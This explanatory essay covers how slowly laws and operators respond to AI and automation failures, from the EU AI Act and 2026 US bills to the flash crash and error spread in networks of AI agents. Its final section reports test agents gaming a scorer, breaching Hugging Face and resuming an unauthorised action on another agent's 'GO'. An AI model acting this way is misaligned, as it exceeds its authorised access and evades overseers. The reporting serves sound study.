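| April 2021 | Commission proposes the Act |
| December 2023 | Parliament and national governments reach a deal |
| August 2024 | Act enters into force |
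| February 2025 | Bans on a few practices begin, including some social scoring |
| August 2025 | Duties for developers of general-purpose models begin |
| August 2026 | Commission can start fining those developers |
| December 2027 | Rules for high-risk uses begin (originally August 2026) |
| August 2028 | Rules for AI inside regulated products, such as toys, begin (originally August 2027) |

The Commission proposed the two postponements in November 2025, mainly because the technical standards that companies would use to comply were late. In 2026, Parliament and the national governments agreed on the new dates.

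High-risk uses include deciding who qualifies for public benefits. The law took about 40 months to go from proposal to entry into force, and the rules for such decisions will start to apply about another 40 months after that. An office already using its software by then has until August 2030 to comply, more than nine years after the proposal. This is still quick compared with the response to leaded petrol, and lawmakers started before most of the harms had appeared.

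### Washington and Canberra in 2026

The United States still had no comprehensive federal law on advanced AI in December 2026. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a 269-page draft, and seven weeks later they introduced its core as the FRONTIER Act. The essay *Congress moves at tech pace* praised this as fast for Congress. By mid-September, 11 AI bills had cleared committee, but none had reached a full House vote (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). By then, the chance to pass anything before November's elections was almost gone, according to Everett and Gold's *Congress' AI safety window is closing* (2026).

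In early December, *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compared three serious proposals. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

- Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards and relies on independent organisations to check models.
- The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model.
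- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with sponsors from both parties, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. It would also let the regulator limit how fast a developer's models gain new abilities.

The SAFE draft would let the commerce secretary halt a dangerous model almost at once, but most of its measures would start 18 months after it became law. If Congress passed it in June 2027, they would start in December 2028. Representative Sara Jacobs, one of its sponsors, said it was "built to adapt as the technology changes" in her office's release, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). All three proposals mainly concern dangerous models and would do little about gradual automation in ordinary offices.

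The White House moved faster by relying on a self-policing accord with no legal force. Six companies signed it at the end of September (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Officials and company leaders set its first deadlines on 3 December (Political Wire, *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*, 2026). The companies are to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December, three months after signing, and to meet further deadlines in January (Stan, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, 2026).

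A government can take months to learn of even a sudden AI incident. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent, an AI system that carries out tasks by itself, breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government learned of this only in September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026). By November the prime minister had called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", and the government was planning tougher rules.

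Three of those five months passed before the government knew there was anything to respond to. A duty to report incidents could shorten such delays cheaply. California already requires large AI developers to report certain serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days, under a law that state senator Scott Wiener introduced in January 2025 and that took effect in January 2026. But this kind of rule only works for distinct events. A profession loses skill gradually, so there is no clear date on which a reporting deadline could start.

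### How far AI moves in the meantime

Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. At that rate, it would fall about 47-fold during the SAFE draft's 18-month delay. A task too expensive to automate when Congress voted could become cheap enough before most of the law applied.

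Legislators cannot easily make up for slowness by planning ahead, because forecasts have also lagged behind AI progress. Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of predictions in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026). Experienced forecasters and the public underestimated progress most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd had predicted that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, by the end of 2026, but they had reached 94% by September.

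Laws have to keep up with the work people actually hand over to AI, though, while benchmarks and prices measure what AI could do. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that adoption lags far behind invention is the best reply to the pacing problem, and European statistics partly support it. Eurostat found that 8% of EU firms with at least ten employees used AI in 2023, 13.5% in 2024 and 20% in 2025. That share grew by roughly 50% to 70% a year, much slower than the technology advanced but still fast for a legislature to keep up with. Some organisations have adopted AI much faster. Anthropic estimated in September 2026, using ratings from its own models, that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February.

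Suppose a regulator notices the problem when benefits offices let software decide 5% of claims without a person reading them. If that share grows by a constant factor each year, then

share when the response takes effect = 5% × (yearly growth factor)^(years of response).

| Years of response | Growing by half each year | Doubling each year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.5% | 10% |
| 2 | 11% | 20% |
| 3 | 17% | 40% |
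| 4 | 25% | 80% |

If the problem doubles every year, a regulator that notices it at 5% and takes three years to respond will face it at 40%, eight times the size. A remedy designed for the smaller problem, such as retraining a few hundred assessors, might by then be far too small. Noticing the problem at 2.5% would gain a year, as much as passing the law a year sooner. Real growth slows as the share approaches 100%, so the formula works only for the early years. Slower adoption helps a great deal, but at 50% yearly growth the problem still more than triples in three years.

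### How urgent matters crowd out structural ones

The March 2026 paper *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* argues that AI could also make governments worse at dealing with slow problems. Policy myopia is the tendency to deal with visible crises before invisible structural risks. In the paper's account, AI systems that select information by how much attention it attracts promote intense, short-lived stories. Politicians respond to those stories, and each crisis takes money and experts away from long-term work. As its expertise shrinks, a government delegates more decisions to AI, which weakens its expertise further. The AI systems also keep pursuing the values people first gave them, even after the public's values have changed.

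A simple formula describes the loss of expertise:

capacity next year = capacity this year × (1 − 0.08 × share of decisions delegated − 0.09 if people are not using their skills).

In this model, lack of practice does more damage than delegation. An office that delegated half its decisions for 15 years would retain about 54% of its capacity if its staff kept practising, and about 12% if they stopped.

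There is little reason to trust the paper's numbers. It takes its rates from studies of outsourcing, memory and other subjects, and the point of no return is anywhere from 8 to 50 years away depending on which plausible rates are used. Its main historical evidence is a claim that US spending on prevention fell from $150 billion in 2007, about 86% of the federal budget, to $92 billion in 2024. But the federal government spent roughly $2.7 trillion in 2007, so $150 billion was less than 6% of the budget.

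There is better evidence for the basic tendency of urgent matters to crowd out others. The political scientists Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra found in 2009 that American voters rewarded presidents' parties for spending on disaster relief but not on preparedness, even though a dollar of preparedness saved about $15 in later damage. The economists Thomas Eisensee and David Strömberg found in 2007 that the United States was less likely to send relief to a foreign disaster during the Olympics, when the news had less room for it. Neither study involved AI, so they don't support the claim that AI will make this tendency worse.

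The paper proposes giving long-term agencies budgets that only a large majority of legislators could change, and reserving some decisions for people. It accepts that this would waste money. Such budgets would keep prevention money from being diverted to the next crisis, but they would also be harder to correct if legislators had funded the wrong agency.

### Using laws that already exist

Governments may not need a new law for every harm. Existing rules on discrimination, negligence, data protection and fair administration apply whether a person or a machine makes the decision, and courts can use them immediately.

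Australia's government took more than three years to correct its Robodebt scheme, even though Parliament did not have to pass anything. From 2016 the government used an automated system, much simpler than modern AI, to estimate benefit claimants' fortnightly earnings from their yearly income, and demanded repayment of supposed debts. Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging income in this way did not fit the law. In November 2019 the government conceded in court that a debt based on averaging was unlawful, and it later refunded hundreds of thousands of people. The correction was slow partly because claimants had to challenge their debts one by one.

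Relying on existing law saves the time it takes to pass a new one, but gathering evidence and enforcing the law still take time. Existing law also helps only if someone has broken it. An office that stops hiring junior staff has usually done nothing unlawful, so nobody can sue over the resulting loss of skill.

### Laws that start or end automatically

Legislators can also decide in advance what will happen if a statistic crosses a threshold. Suppose parliament orders that once software alone decides 20% of claims, every office must have a person decide a tenth of its claims. If the share stood at 5% and doubled yearly, the requirement would take effect after two years without another debate, though someone would have to start publishing the share.

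A rule can miss the harm it targets if the threshold that triggers it is badly chosen. Under the EU's AI Act, developers of general-purpose models have extra duties once training has used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. If developers learn to build equally capable models with less computation, some of those models will stay below the threshold, although the European Commission can adjust it without a new law.

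American unemployment insurance law contains a shifting baseline. A state's jobless workers automatically qualify for extra weeks of benefits if the state's insured unemployment rate reaches 5% and is at least 20% above its level in the previous two years. After the 2008 crisis, unemployment stayed high for so long that it was high in the comparison years too, and states risked losing the extra weeks while many people were still out of work. In December 2010 Congress temporarily let states compare with the previous three years instead. An automatic response to a slow AI harm would need a fixed baseline, such as how many claims an office's staff could judge correctly before it bought AI software.

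A sunset clause makes a law expire unless the legislature renews it, so politicians have to revisit the subject. Most temporary powers in Britain's Coronavirus Act lapsed after two years. The American draft of June 2026 would have overridden some state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Under the draft, the federal centre that evaluates AI would also have lost its powers after three years, according to a report carried by ArcaMax.

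If a divided Congress had done nothing when the two clauses expired, states would have regained their power to regulate, while the federal government would have lost its own. A similar expiry ended the American ban on many semi-automatic weapons in 2004. For slow harms, it is therefore safer to put an expiry date on the permission to automate than on the regulator's powers. Parliament could let software decide claims unaided for five years at a time, with offices returning to human decisions unless Parliament voted to renew. But if the offices had lost their assessors by the fifth year, legislators would have little choice but to renew.

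## When do automated systems fail too fast for people to intervene?

Even the emergency laws of 2008 and 2020 took days to pass. Some automated systems fail within minutes or milliseconds and do most of their damage before anyone understands the problem. People can't react to such failures in time, so they have to prepare the remedy in advance.

Three durations describe such a failure:

- Time to fail runs from the first fault to serious damage.
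- Time to halt runs from the first fault until a person or an automatic safeguard stops it.
- Time to recover runs from the halt until normal service returns.

People can prevent serious damage only if the time to halt is shorter than the time to fail.

### Normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow set out the best-known theory of such failures in *Normal Accidents* (1984), written after the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. He argued that two properties make a system prone to accidents that no design can prevent. Interactive complexity means the parts affect one another in ways designers and operators cannot foresee. Tight coupling means the links between parts leave no slack, so trouble in one part spreads to the next before anyone can step in.

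In *Accidents, Normal*, Perrow traces the Three Mile Island accident to four failures, any one of which the operators could have handled easily. Three of them had happened before, and the fourth was in a newly installed safety device. Together, the failures produced instrument readings that were correct but misleading. The operators followed their training, which made things worse, and over half the core melted. Perrow thinks the whole core could have melted if someone who arrived about two hours in had not seen what the others had missed.

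His chart sorts systems by both properties. These are some of his examples:

| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| Tight coupling | Dams, rail transport | Nuclear plants, chemical plants, aircraft |
| Loose coupling | Assembly lines, post offices | Universities, welfare agencies |

Nuclear plants can fail quickly and through unexpected interactions. Perrow called such accidents "normal", although they are rare, because they follow from the system's design. Dams can also fail suddenly, but engineers understand how they fail. Unexpected interactions are common in a university, but it can replace an absent teacher or delay a decision.

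The benefits office was at first complex but loosely coupled, because caseworkers took weeks over a claim and could set it aside if something looked odd. Software that rechecks every claim daily and changes payments at once removes that slack. Automation can therefore make an office more tightly coupled even if it reduces mistakes.

Adding safety devices does not necessarily help, because each one is another part that can fail or affect the rest of the system. At Chernobyl in 1986, tests of a new safety system helped cause the disaster. Perrow favored simplifying dangerous systems, adding slack or, in the worst cases, abandoning them.

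### Organisations that rarely fail

Researchers at Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, studied organisations that had far fewer accidents than Perrow's theory seemed to imply. On American aircraft carriers, crews launched and landed jets on a short, crowded deck, close to fuel and weapons, and many of the sailors were new. The researchers found that crews trained constantly, several people watched each landing, and people were rewarded for reporting mistakes. Even a junior sailor could stop a landing. In air traffic control, colleagues gathered around a busy controller's screen to watch for conflicts the controller might miss.

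High-reliability theory, which grew out of this work, holds that good organisation can make hazardous technology very safe. Perrow had argued that tight coupling required central control, because there is no time to consult, while complexity required local control, because only the people nearest a problem can understand it. But the carriers seemed to manage both, with officers giving orders by rank in quiet periods and authority passing to whoever had the relevant expertise when the deck was busy.

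The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the history of American nuclear weapons. He found many near misses, although no weapon had ever detonated by accident, a record that had seemed to favor high-reliability theory. One night during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and raised a sabotage alarm. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, faulty wiring set off the wrong alarm, which sent pilots to take off in nuclear-armed fighters. An officer stopped them by driving onto the runway and flashing the car's lights.

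Sagan concluded that Perrow's theory explained this record better, partly because military units had protected their own interests and often failed to learn from mistakes. The wiring fault was in a safety device, as Perrow would expect, but a supporter of high-reliability theory could reply that the officer still had enough time to find a car and stop the planes.

Critics complain that normal accident theory is hard to falsify. It predicts that an accident will come eventually but not when, so a long safe record never refutes it, and Perrow gave no precise way to measure complexity or coupling. He also says that Bhopal, Chernobyl and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger were not true system accidents, because people had made large, avoidable mistakes, so the theory explains few of the most famous disasters. However, Perrow cites a study that measured both properties in the petrochemical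 industry and supported his theory. He also admits that the computer failures at the start of 2000 stayed isolated, which showed that the world was less tightly coupled than many had thought.

### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

Financial markets offer better evidence about speed, because exchanges record every trade. On 6 May 2010, American share prices were already falling because of the debt crisis in Europe. *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, the official report by staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, describes what happened next.

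At 2:32 p.m. in New York, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The E-mini is a futures contract whose price follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. Officials identified the seller as Waddell & Reed. It had once taken more than five hours to sell as many contracts, using a mixture of manual trading and programs that took account of price and time. This time it used a program that ignored both and took 20 minutes. The program's only target was

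contracts to sell each minute = 9% × contracts traded in the previous minute.

If the market traded 20,000 contracts in one minute, the program's target for the next minute would be to sell 1,800. If other computers then traded the same contracts back and forth until volume reached 40,000 a minute, the target would double to 3,600, even though no new buyers had appeared.

High-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the first contracts. They rarely held more than three or four thousand, and at 2:41 they began selling. The E-mini fell about 3% in four minutes. Other traders bought the cheap contracts and sold matching shares, which spread the fall to the stock market.

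Between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27, high-frequency traders traded over 27,000 contracts, mostly with one another, but increased their combined holdings by only about 200. The price fell another 1.7% in those few seconds. Orders to buy had shrunk to less than 1% of their level that morning.

The last part of the fall was too fast for anyone to follow. CME Group, which runs the exchange, told the SEC in a letter that the E-mini lost 12.75 points, more than 1% of its value, in about half a second. Nearly half of that loss came within 5 milliseconds, as stop orders took effect. Stop orders are standing instructions to sell once the price falls to a chosen level, so each sale can set off the next.

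At 2:45:28 the exchange's computers automatically stopped trading for five seconds. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, explains that this safeguard is meant to stop such chains of orders from pushing the price beyond a set range. During the pause, traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but the exchange carried none out. It then reopened with an auction. Prices steadied and began to rise, even though the mutual fund's program kept selling until about 2:51. CME Group (2010) credits the pause with letting buyers return. The exchange has an interest in praising its own safeguard, but the official report gives a similar account.

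Individual shares had a separate crisis. Many trading firms' systems had their own built-in pauses, which stopped them from trading when prices moved too far. Staff then had to work out whether the prices were real or errors in the data, and many firms withdrew. Some went back to trading by hand, but volume had risen almost tenfold, so they could handle only some of their usual shares. With so few buyers left, computers matched sellers with placeholder quotes nobody had expected to use, and some shares sold for a penny and others for $100,000.

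Safety pauses both ended the crash and made it worse. The exchange paused all E-mini trading at once until buyers and sellers could be matched. But when firms paused their own trading separately, the market lost buyers while sellers kept arriving.

By about 3:00 p.m. most shares had returned to sensible prices, and by 3:08 the E-mini was nearly back to its level before the steep fall. The main indexes had dropped 5% to 6% within minutes, on top of an earlier fall of over 4%, but closed only about 3% down. That evening the exchanges and the industry's regulator agreed to cancel more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40.

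Researchers still disagree about the cause. Kirilenko and colleagues found that high-frequency traders did not change their behaviour when prices collapsed. Together with other short-term intermediaries, they never held more than 6,000 contracts, far too few to absorb the sale. In another paper titled *The Flash Crash*, Menkveld and Yueshen suggest that the trading that normally keeps prices aligned across markets had broken down, leaving the fund to rely on local buyers. American authorities blamed Navinder Sarao, a British trader, for placing large sell orders that he never meant to fulfil. Regulators said in their complaint, quoted in Nautilus, that his trading "directly contributed" to the crash, and in 2016 he pleaded guilty to manipulating the market.

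These explanations are partly compatible. If ordinary trading by high-frequency firms helped turn a large sale into a crash, no program had to malfunction, which is close to what Perrow predicted.

Regulators began testing pauses for individual shares within about five weeks, but the new safeguards also caused problems. On 24 August 2015, they paused trading nearly 1,300 times in 471 shares and funds when prices fell sharply at the opening. Traders could not reliably value a fund by the shares it held while some of those shares were paused.

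### Price changes faster than a human reaction

The flash crash took minutes, but much smaller crashes can last less than a second. *Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time* (Johnson, Zhao and colleagues, 2013) argued that markets behave differently at such speeds. An earlier version, *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology* (2012), reported 18,520 sudden crashes and spikes in American shares between 2006 and 2011. In each, the price moved at least ten times in the same direction and changed by more than 0.8% within 1.5 seconds. For comparison, a chess grandmaster needs about 0.65 seconds just to realise that her king is in checkmate.

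The researchers found that the sizes of events lasting over a second followed the usual market pattern, but that the pattern broke down once they included shorter events. They explained this with a model in which trading programs choose strategies based on recent price movements. A program that uses the last m movements has about 2^(m+1) distinct strategies. Very fast programs have to be simple, so they use few past movements. If 100 programs each use two movements, they have only 8 strategies among them and will often buy or sell together, whereas with nine movements they have 1,024 and will rarely coincide. Quadrupling the number of programs makes typical price swings about four times as large when many programs share the same strategies, but only doubles them when few do.

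The model fits the pattern but does not show that machines caused these events, and Johnson and colleagues invited other explanations. Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr offer one in *Ultrafast Extreme Events* (2025). They studied 100 heavily traded American shares and counted 526 such events in 2014 and 1,461 in 2021. Much of the increase came from one day, 28 January 2021, which had 492. Their evidence pointed to brief shortages of orders, which both people and computers can cause by cancelling offers to buy or sell. Many prices did not rebound over the next 50 to 100 trades.

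Either way, people could not have intervened while prices were moving. But most of these events were small changes in the price of a single share, so they show that markets can move too fast for people without showing that such movements usually do much damage.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital, an American brokerage firm, had enough time to react in August 2012 but nearly went bankrupt anyway. According to the SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013), a technician installed new code on only seven of eight servers. The eighth still held an old trading function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005, programmers had moved the part that counted completed trades and determined when the function should stop, and nobody had tested the function since. The new code reused the signal that had once switched the old function on.

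When the market opened at 9:30 a.m. on 1 August, the eighth server began sending orders without stopping. In about 45 minutes it turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades. Knight lost over $460 million, about $10 million a minute.

From about 8:01, Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails mentioning the disabled function, but the company had not designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them. Once trading began, senior staff saw a huge position building up but had no procedure for disconnecting the system. Technicians tried to repair it while it ran. In one attempt they removed the new code from the seven healthy servers, which switched on the old function there too.

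High-reliability theorists could fairly cite this case as support for their view. According to the SEC, a simple check by a second person could have prevented the failure, and Knight had not required one. Yet the failed repair resembles Three Mile Island, where trained people also made a confusing situation worse. An operator who does not understand a fault may do better to stop the whole system than to look for the right repair, if stopping it is safe.

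A group of investors supplied Knight with $400 million five days later, and Knight merged with one of them, Getco, the following year. The SEC also fined Knight $12 million (Los Angeles Times, *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine*, 2013).

### Failures in shared infrastructure

Recovery takes longer when a fault leaves many machines in need of repair. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to Windows computers running its software. The computers crashed, and many crashed again each time they restarted. Microsoft estimated that the update affected 8.5 million computers, less than 1% of all Windows machines, but these included computers at airlines, hospitals and banks. Delta Air Lines alone cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days.

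CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, which protected computers that had not yet received it but did not repair the others. Many of those could not stay running long enough to download a correction, so technicians had to start them in a special mode and delete a file by hand. At 15 minutes each, repairing 8.5 million computers this way would take more than two million hours. By 29 July, ten days after the update, the number of Windows computers online with the software had returned to about 99% of its usual level.

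In October 2025, automated programs at Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computing to other companies, deleted all the working internet addresses in one region for DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services depend on. One program had fallen behind while applying an old list of addresses. Another applied a newer list and began deleting outdated lists. The slow program, relying on a check it had made before the delay, then replaced the new list with its old one, which the cleanup also deleted. The programs could not repair the fault themselves.

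AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* dates the database errors from 11:48 p.m. to 2:40 a.m. Pacific time, but the whole disruption lasted about 14 and a half hours. InfoQ (2025) lists the service that starts new virtual servers among those that failed in turn. The system that manages those servers had lost contact with many physical machines and became overloaded when it tried to reconnect to them all. Later, a safety device again prolonged a failure when automatic health checks took working equipment out of service. Engineers restored the equipment by switching off the automatic response.

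A series of outages in November 2026 raised the question of whether they might be connected. On 11 November, Microsoft's email and workplace tools failed around the world. Within a week, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the National Security Agency also had problems, and a communications failure at the Federal Aviation Administration grounded aircraft for hours. Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026) reported in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* that the American government saw "zero" indication that the outages were linked or that attackers had caused them. A cyberattack on an unclassified CIA system that month was a separate incident.

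Microsoft partly blamed a failure during a server upgrade, according to Grantham-Philips and colleagues. They also describe how AI could contribute indirectly. AI tools are finding security flaws faster, so companies are rushing to install patches, which can cause outages. This pressure could make failures more common everywhere without one failure causing another. Better barriers between systems would then do little to prevent a cluster of failures, although slower and more careful updates might help.

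### What made recovery possible

The four failures with the clearest timings differed more in how long recovery took than in how quickly they began:

| Failure | Time to fail | Time to halt | Time to recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flash crash (E-mini) | About 9 minutes | About 13 minutes | About 20 minutes |
| Knight Capital | Minutes | About 45 minutes | 5 days to secure a rescue |
| CrowdStrike | Minutes | 78 minutes | About 10 days |
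| AWS | Almost immediate | Under 3 hours | About 12 more hours |

An automatic five-second pause helped the E-mini futures market recover quickly. This worked because a market can safely stop for that long and every order passed through one exchange. An aircraft cannot stop in flight, and networks of AI agents may have no single point where anyone can pause them all.

The exchanges could also undo some of the damage from the flash crash by cancelling trades. Knight had to keep most of its bad trades, so it needed outside money. Its rescuers had money to offer because they had not run the faulty code. If most large brokers had used the same code, there might have been nobody able to rescue them.

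Manual work helped in several cases, but only to a limited extent. AWS engineers restored the missing addresses, and some airline staff wrote boarding passes by hand during the CrowdStrike outage. The traders who returned to manual work during the flash crash were soon overwhelmed.

All of these recoveries depended on people, money or equipment that the failure had not affected, so they are weak evidence about what would happen if everything failed at once.

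Suppose a faulty update to the benefits office's software stops payments to 100,000 of its two million claimants overnight. If the office still has 38 caseworkers, each able to review 21 claims a day, correcting the errors by hand would take about 125 working days. If the software needed a person's approval to stop more than 1,000 payments in a day, the same staff could correct the errors in less than two days. A saved copy of the previous day's payment list would let the office restore the payments within hours. Existing payments would have to continue while the software waited for approval, because switching off the whole system would cut off all two million claimants.

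## Could networks of AI agents fail this way, and what would stop them?

Most of the programs in those failures followed fixed rules, so engineers could eventually reconstruct what had gone wrong. Organisations are now giving similar work to AI agents, which choose their own steps towards a goal. Agents act in open settings such as the web, where nobody can list every situation in advance. They communicate in ordinary language, so one agent can pass almost any mistake to another. They also adapt to one another. Many run on the same few models, so they may all make the same mistake at once.

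Suppose the benefits office replaces its software with a team of agents. One of them reads new regulations and wrongly tells the others that seasonal workers no longer qualify. The agents that decide claims start refusing these workers. The housing office has its own agents that check whether tenants receive benefits, and they then start cancelling the workers' rent support. No program has crashed, and all but the first agent have done their jobs correctly with the information they had.

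Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, distinguish three ways groups of agents can fail. In miscoordination, agents with the same goal fail to work together. In conflict, agents with different goals fail to cooperate. In collusion, agents cooperate where people want them to compete, for example by keeping prices high. They also list seven risk factors: unequal information, network effects, selection pressures, destabilising feedback, lack of trust, weak security, and goals or abilities that emerge only in a group.

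The housing example is mainly a network effect. Hammond and colleagues expect such effects to grow because companies can copy agents cheaply, and because agents act quickly and can connect to many others. An agent can therefore pass every test alone and still contribute to a failure in a network. In a small experiment, they had GPT-3.5 rewrite 100 news articles repeatedly in different styles. The model could answer about 96% of factual questions from the original articles, but under 60% from the eighth rewrite. Newer models would probably lose less, and some styles, such as a humorous one, make changes more likely. Still, the articles lost facts without an attack or an obvious malfunction.

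### How one fault multiplies

If each affected agent affects R others in the next step, then on average

new cases at step n = R^n.

The failure dies out if R is below 1 and grows if R is above 1. At ten seconds a step, 17 steps take just under three minutes:

| R | New cases at step 17 | Total cases by then |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Almost none | 2 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 8.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 18 |
| 1.5 | 985 | About 2,950 |
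| 2 | 131,072 | About 262,000 |

Real growth slows once most of the agents that could adopt the fault have done so.

Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, adapt this reasoning from the study of epidemics. In the simplest version of their model,

R = number of agents that an affected agent passes its work to × chance that each one adopts the fault.

Running agents on the same model can raise the chance that a fault spreads from one agent to another. Suppose each agent contacts five others, and a fault misleads half of those that run on the sender's model. If every agent runs on that model, each misled agent misleads 2.5 others on average, so R is 2.5. If the agents are spread evenly over five models, and the fault misleads only a tenth of the agents on other models, the average chance falls to 18% and R to 0.9.

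Limiting contact lowers the first number. With one contact each, R would be 0.5 even if all the agents shared a model. Making agents wait slows the spread but leaves R at 1.5 in the earlier example. If each step took ten minutes instead of ten seconds, the 17 steps would take almost three hours, which might be long enough for a person to step in.

A large network is also likely to produce the first fault by itself. If an agent goes wrong once in 10,000 tasks, a network that carries out 50,000 independent tasks a day has a 99% chance of at least one fault daily. Making each agent more reliable helps, but the network still needs a way to keep R below 1.

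### Planting errors in teams of agents

Experiments suggest that R can be high in small teams. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, tested six popular frameworks for building teams of agents. They gave the first agent an outdated notice about where to find some data, then counted how many agents relied on it. In five of the six frameworks, every agent eventually did, even in teams where one agent was assigned to review the others' work.

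How far an error spread depended heavily on where it started. In one framework where a supervisor directs the other agents, an error that began with the supervisor reached the whole team, while one that began with a worker reached 9.7% of it. Delay also led the team to do more work based on the error. When the researchers corrected it at the second step, the team had produced one round of such work, compared with an average of 3.9 rounds by the sixth step.

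The researchers put the notice in the first agent's standing instructions, which agents have good reason to trust. When they inserted a bare false claim through ordinary messages or documents, it affected the final result in fewer than 12% of runs in most settings. The high figures therefore show how far an error can spread once an agent has accepted it, but they are weak evidence of how often agents accept one.

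Wu and colleagues at the Chinese company Tencent tested whether an agent would continue harmful work that another agent had begun. They wrote 20 scenarios and ran them on four models. On normal tasks, the agents carried out a prohibited action in 0% to 5% of scenarios. When they took over work already heading towards such an action, they carried it out in 40% to 95%. The agents were less likely to take the same action when asked for it directly.

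If each affected agent handed its work to two others, those rates would imply an R between 0.8 and 1.9. But Wu and colleagues warn that R cannot be read directly from a one-step test. They generated the harmful work with a model modified to refuse less often, ran each scenario once per model, and did not test whether the second agent would pass the work to a third.

Companies may be able to identify which teams of AI agents are prone to spreading errors before using them. *From Local Errors to System Failures* (Yu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measured how individual agents responded to mistakes in the messages they received, and used this to predict how errors would spread through six kinds of team. The predictions had a correlation of 0.84 with the results (1 would be perfect), compared with 0.47 for a simpler statistical method. The tasks tested knowledge and reasoning, so the method might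 do worse in a real office, where agents also change records and deal with outsiders.

### When agents share a model

Asking several agents to check a decision helps little if they all make the same mistakes. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, a 2026 paper on forecasting agents, found that the errors of agents running on the same model had an average correlation of 0.68. The number of independent forecasters that such a group is worth is

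number of agents ÷ (1 + (number of agents − 1) × correlation),

so ten agents are worth only about 1.4. A market of ten honest agents was right 67.6% of the time and a single agent 70.2%, although that difference could be due to chance.

Using models from different companies may not solve the problem. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 forecasting questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. These figures probably overstate how alike the models are. When an unlikely event happens, all sensible forecasters, including human experts, will have given it too low a probability, so their errors will be correlated. But if models do share many weaknesses, mixing them offers little protection. In the example with five models, R would be 2.1 instead of 0.9 if the fault misled 40% of the agents on other models.

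A shared model can also do harm without anything spreading. According to *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026), Kleinberg and Raghavan showed in 2021 that organisations can each have good reason to adopt the same scoring system, yet do worse overall than if they had judged separately. If that system misjudged a claimant, every office that used it would give the same wrong answer.

### The attack on Hugging Face

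In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. It launched tens of thousands of agents that were meant to work separately. Some of their tasks were impossible, and agents that got stuck began leaving messages for one another. Hundreds of them eventually broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, concluded that the agents were mainly looking for clues about how to fool the program that scored the test. It also found that this program did not include the check they were trying to get around.

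About 1,200 agents used the main message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. Three hours after the first message, 53 agents had posted on the board. If that number had kept multiplying at the same rate, it would have reached about 2,800 three hours later, but only 76 agents had posted by then. Many more arrived when OpenAI launched new batches of agents. A constant R therefore describes the board's growth poorly.

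Participation in the attack spread much faster among agents already using the board. On 11 July it rose from about 20% to over 90% after one agent reported a breakthrough. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent that stopped because its next action was unauthorised, then continued when another agent posted "GO". Other agents refused to take part.

People were slow to recognise what was happening:

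| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using an earlier message board |
| 4–7 July | Agents cause an outage; OpenAI rebuilds the affected system and restarts its tests |
| 8 July | Agents set up the main message board |
| 11 July | The large-scale attack on Hugging Face begins |
| 13 July | Hugging Face cuts off the agents' access |
| 19 July | An alert leads OpenAI to investigate |
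| 20 July | OpenAI connects the activity to Hugging Face |

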